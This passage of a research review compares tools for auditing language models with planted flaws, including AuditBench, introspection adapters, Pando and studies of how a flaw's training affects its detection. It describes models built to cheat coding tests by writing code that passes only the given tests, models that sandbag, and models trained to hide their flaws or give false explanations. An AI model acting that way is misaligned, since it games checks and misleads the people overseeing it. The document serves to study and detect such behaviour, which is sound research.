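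A tool can also distract the investigator from better ideas. With the Petri summaries, the investigator found concern for animals in 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 with chat alone. It asked the suspect about a third as many questions, and in half of these runs it used them to test ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. But the summaries raised the number of successes for another flaw, agreeing with mistaken users, from 17 to 41.

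Finally, the investigator has to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. These were relevant, and someone who already knew about the cheating would have called them strong evidence, but the investigator followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

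### Better versions of the tools

The ranking of methods depends heavily on how well each tool is built. Honesty steering was the most harmful tool in AuditBench, yet *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 91% with a different honesty direction and a more careful way of applying it. On the same models, the original tool reached 35% to 39%, and an investigator without steering reached 42% to 44%. The test covered only models trained on documents, which are the easier half of the benchmark.

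In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models to describe their own flaws. They plant known behaviours in about 600 copies of one model, then train one small set of additional weights, the adapter, that makes each copy report its planted behaviour. They then add the adapter to a suspect model built from the same original. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool in their comparison.

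The adapter is better at reporting a model's behaviours than their cause. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a replica of the model from Marks and colleagues' game, which has 52 planted behaviours that all serve one objective. The adapter reported 16 of the behaviours, compared with two reported by the model without it, but never mentioned the objective. On Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models, 33.0% of the adapter's reports described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on models that do not sandbag. Such reports are therefore a useful warning sign, but are far from enough to establish that a model is sandbagging.

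Like comparison with a reference model, the adapter is much less effective when the original model already has the flaw. The share of correct reports fell from 22% to 8% for one behaviour and from 26% to 10% for another when the behaviour was present before the adapter's training.

### The same ten queries for every method

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoid the unequal budgets of AuditBench. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. The decisions followed a hidden rule that used only one to four of the ten. For every method, an investigator saw the same ten examples with the model's decisions, plus the output of one tool on those examples, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

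The researchers also trained some copies of the models to explain the true rule and others to give a false explanation, and did not teach the rest any explanation. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they were false or absent, gradient attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably improve accuracy.

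Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients mostly reflect which information drives the decision, while the other tools mostly reflect which information is present. This is a modest success for attribution on a cue that occupies a small, clearly separated part of the input. But the rule applies to every input, so the experiment doesn't test whether the methods can detect rare flaws.

### How planting a flaw changes the audit

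The result of auditing a planted flaw may depend as much on how the flaw was planted as on what it is. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and mentions of submarines in military contexts. They planted each in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training until the behaviour appeared about equally often on relevant prompts and almost never on others.

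The seven versions of a behaviour occurred at about the same rate, but some were much easier to detect than others with each of the four white-box tools, so ease of detection depends on more than how often a behaviour occurs. The ranking of training methods by difficulty of detection changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Models that acquired the behaviour during an ordinary stage of chatbot training were usually among the hardest to audit.

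Copying a behaviour from one model to another made it even harder to detect. The researchers trained clean "student" models on answers from "teacher" models that already had the behaviour. Activation oracles identified it in 16.3% of attempts on the students, compared with 41.1% on models with directly planted behaviours, although the students showed it about as often. One possible reason is that direct planting uses text in an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace, while a student is trained only on its teacher's normal writing.

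Mixing unrelated text into the training data had no consistent effect on the activation oracle's accuracy. In eight comparisons, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. An auditor therefore cannot assume that mixing always makes a planted flaw harder to detect, even though Minder and colleagues had found that it reliably weakens the trace in activation differences.

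Damage to the rest of the model also matters. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to Train Your Model Organism*, 2026) examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). They also retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that better preserved these abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most ability, so damage to the models may partly explain its poor result in *Pando*.

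The two studies use different meanings of realism, which may be why realistic models seem harder to audit in one and easier in the other. Szablewski and colleagues varied how they introduced the behaviour in training, while Wang and colleagues measured whether the model kept its other abilities after training.

Wang and colleagues then planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in medical models and audited the 163 models that learned the bias they were given. Race bias was the easiest to find and age bias the hardest. All three white-box tools helped with race, but honesty steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Black-box methods did better the more often the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). A white-box tool detected more of the race bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias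 in models with better conversational ability. The researchers stress that these are correlations, which do not show that preserving a model's abilities changes how easy it is to audit.

Planting a behaviour can also add unintended flaws. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, planted four AuditBench behaviours in a Qwen model with invented documents. Afterwards, the probability the models assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and their preferences between unrelated things became less consistent. An auditor could notice that such a model was flawed without learning anything about the planted behaviour. Training the model before its chatbot stage and then adding the weight change to the finished chatbot reduced the Harry Potter figure to 25%.

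AuditBench contained such a side effect. An error in the data for the stronger training against confession taught models to keep writing after their own answer and produce the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they sampled, then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The scores in the table above come from the retrained models.

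### Explaining flaws that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues collected odd answers that ordinary models give to real users' prompts, instead of planting flaws in the models. Their investigator looked for the cause of each answer by editing the prompt, as in the example of the misread function. The results can also be used to test interpretability tools, since an explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict which edits will change it.

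The test used 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, each stating that a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It was given the conversation in all four conditions, and in three of them it could also call a white-box tool up to five times. One of these tools, the natural-language autoencoder, describes activations in words.

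| Information | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same with a second suspect model and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the predictor. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the autoencoder lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.654.

The tools changed Opus's predictions but did not improve them overall. With the autoencoder, Opus recognised fewer of the edits that mattered (63% instead of 73%) and more of those that did not (81% instead of 74%). The tools' output usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how they were connected. The autoencoder's output included the connection for three of the 479 true claims the researchers checked.

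Karvonen and colleagues argue that the same tools do better on planted flaws because narrow fine-tuning can make a model represent a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word. An auditor then only has to notice the concept that doesn't belong. The cause of a natural flaw is often an ordinary part of the prompt, like the parameter names "max" and "min", so nothing looks out of place.

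The experiment was limited to behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of answers to a given prompt, and to causes that an edit to the prompt can isolate. The tools could read activations but not change them, which excluded steering and activation patching. The predictor already knew what the odd behaviour was, whereas an auditor often has to discover it. In practice, nobody needs to predict the effect of an edit they can try, and a complete investigation by editing prompts cost about one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

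### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons shows how localization itself affects detection. To find out, researchers would need to plant one behaviour at several rates of occurrence and several degrees of internal spread, then audit every version with every method on the same budget.

Researchers could train models to recommend a fictitious brand of vitamins, using nine combinations of three trigger rates and three degrees of internal spread. They could set the rates by tying the recommendation to subjects that come up in one in ten, one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 ordinary prompts. They could try to vary the spread by limiting which layers fine-tuning may change. But they would have to measure the spread with activation patching, since Haseeb and Tahir found that weight changes throughout a network can act largely through five attention heads.

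The behaviour would have to be equally strong in all nine whenever its subject comes up, and the models' other abilities would have to be equally intact. Each combination would need several models, trained in different ways, because Szablewski and colleagues found large differences between training methods. Counting false alarms would require clean models. A fair budget would include the audited model's answers and the computing time as well as the investigator's words.

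Such an experiment would be large but feasible. To distinguish a success rate of 35% from one of 50%, with the same significance level and power as in the earlier examples, researchers need about 170 audits per method in each combination, which they could split into 17 audits on each of ten models. With nine combinations and five methods, that makes 90 models and 7,650 audits, fewer than the 11,648 audits in AuditBench. Ten models per combination may still be too few if the training method matters as much as it did for Szablewski and colleagues.

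Existing studies contain parts of this design. Szablewski and colleagues come closest for language models, but they held each behaviour's rate of occurrence constant and did not measure internal spread. They suggest training each behaviour at several rates as a next step. Zhong and colleagues gave every method the same queries and varied how many pieces of information the rule used. For images, *ICON decomposition* varied how strongly ten models relied on an artifact. Kane and colleagues varied the share of weights an auditor may retrain, which is a setting of their method and not a property of the flaw. They have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.
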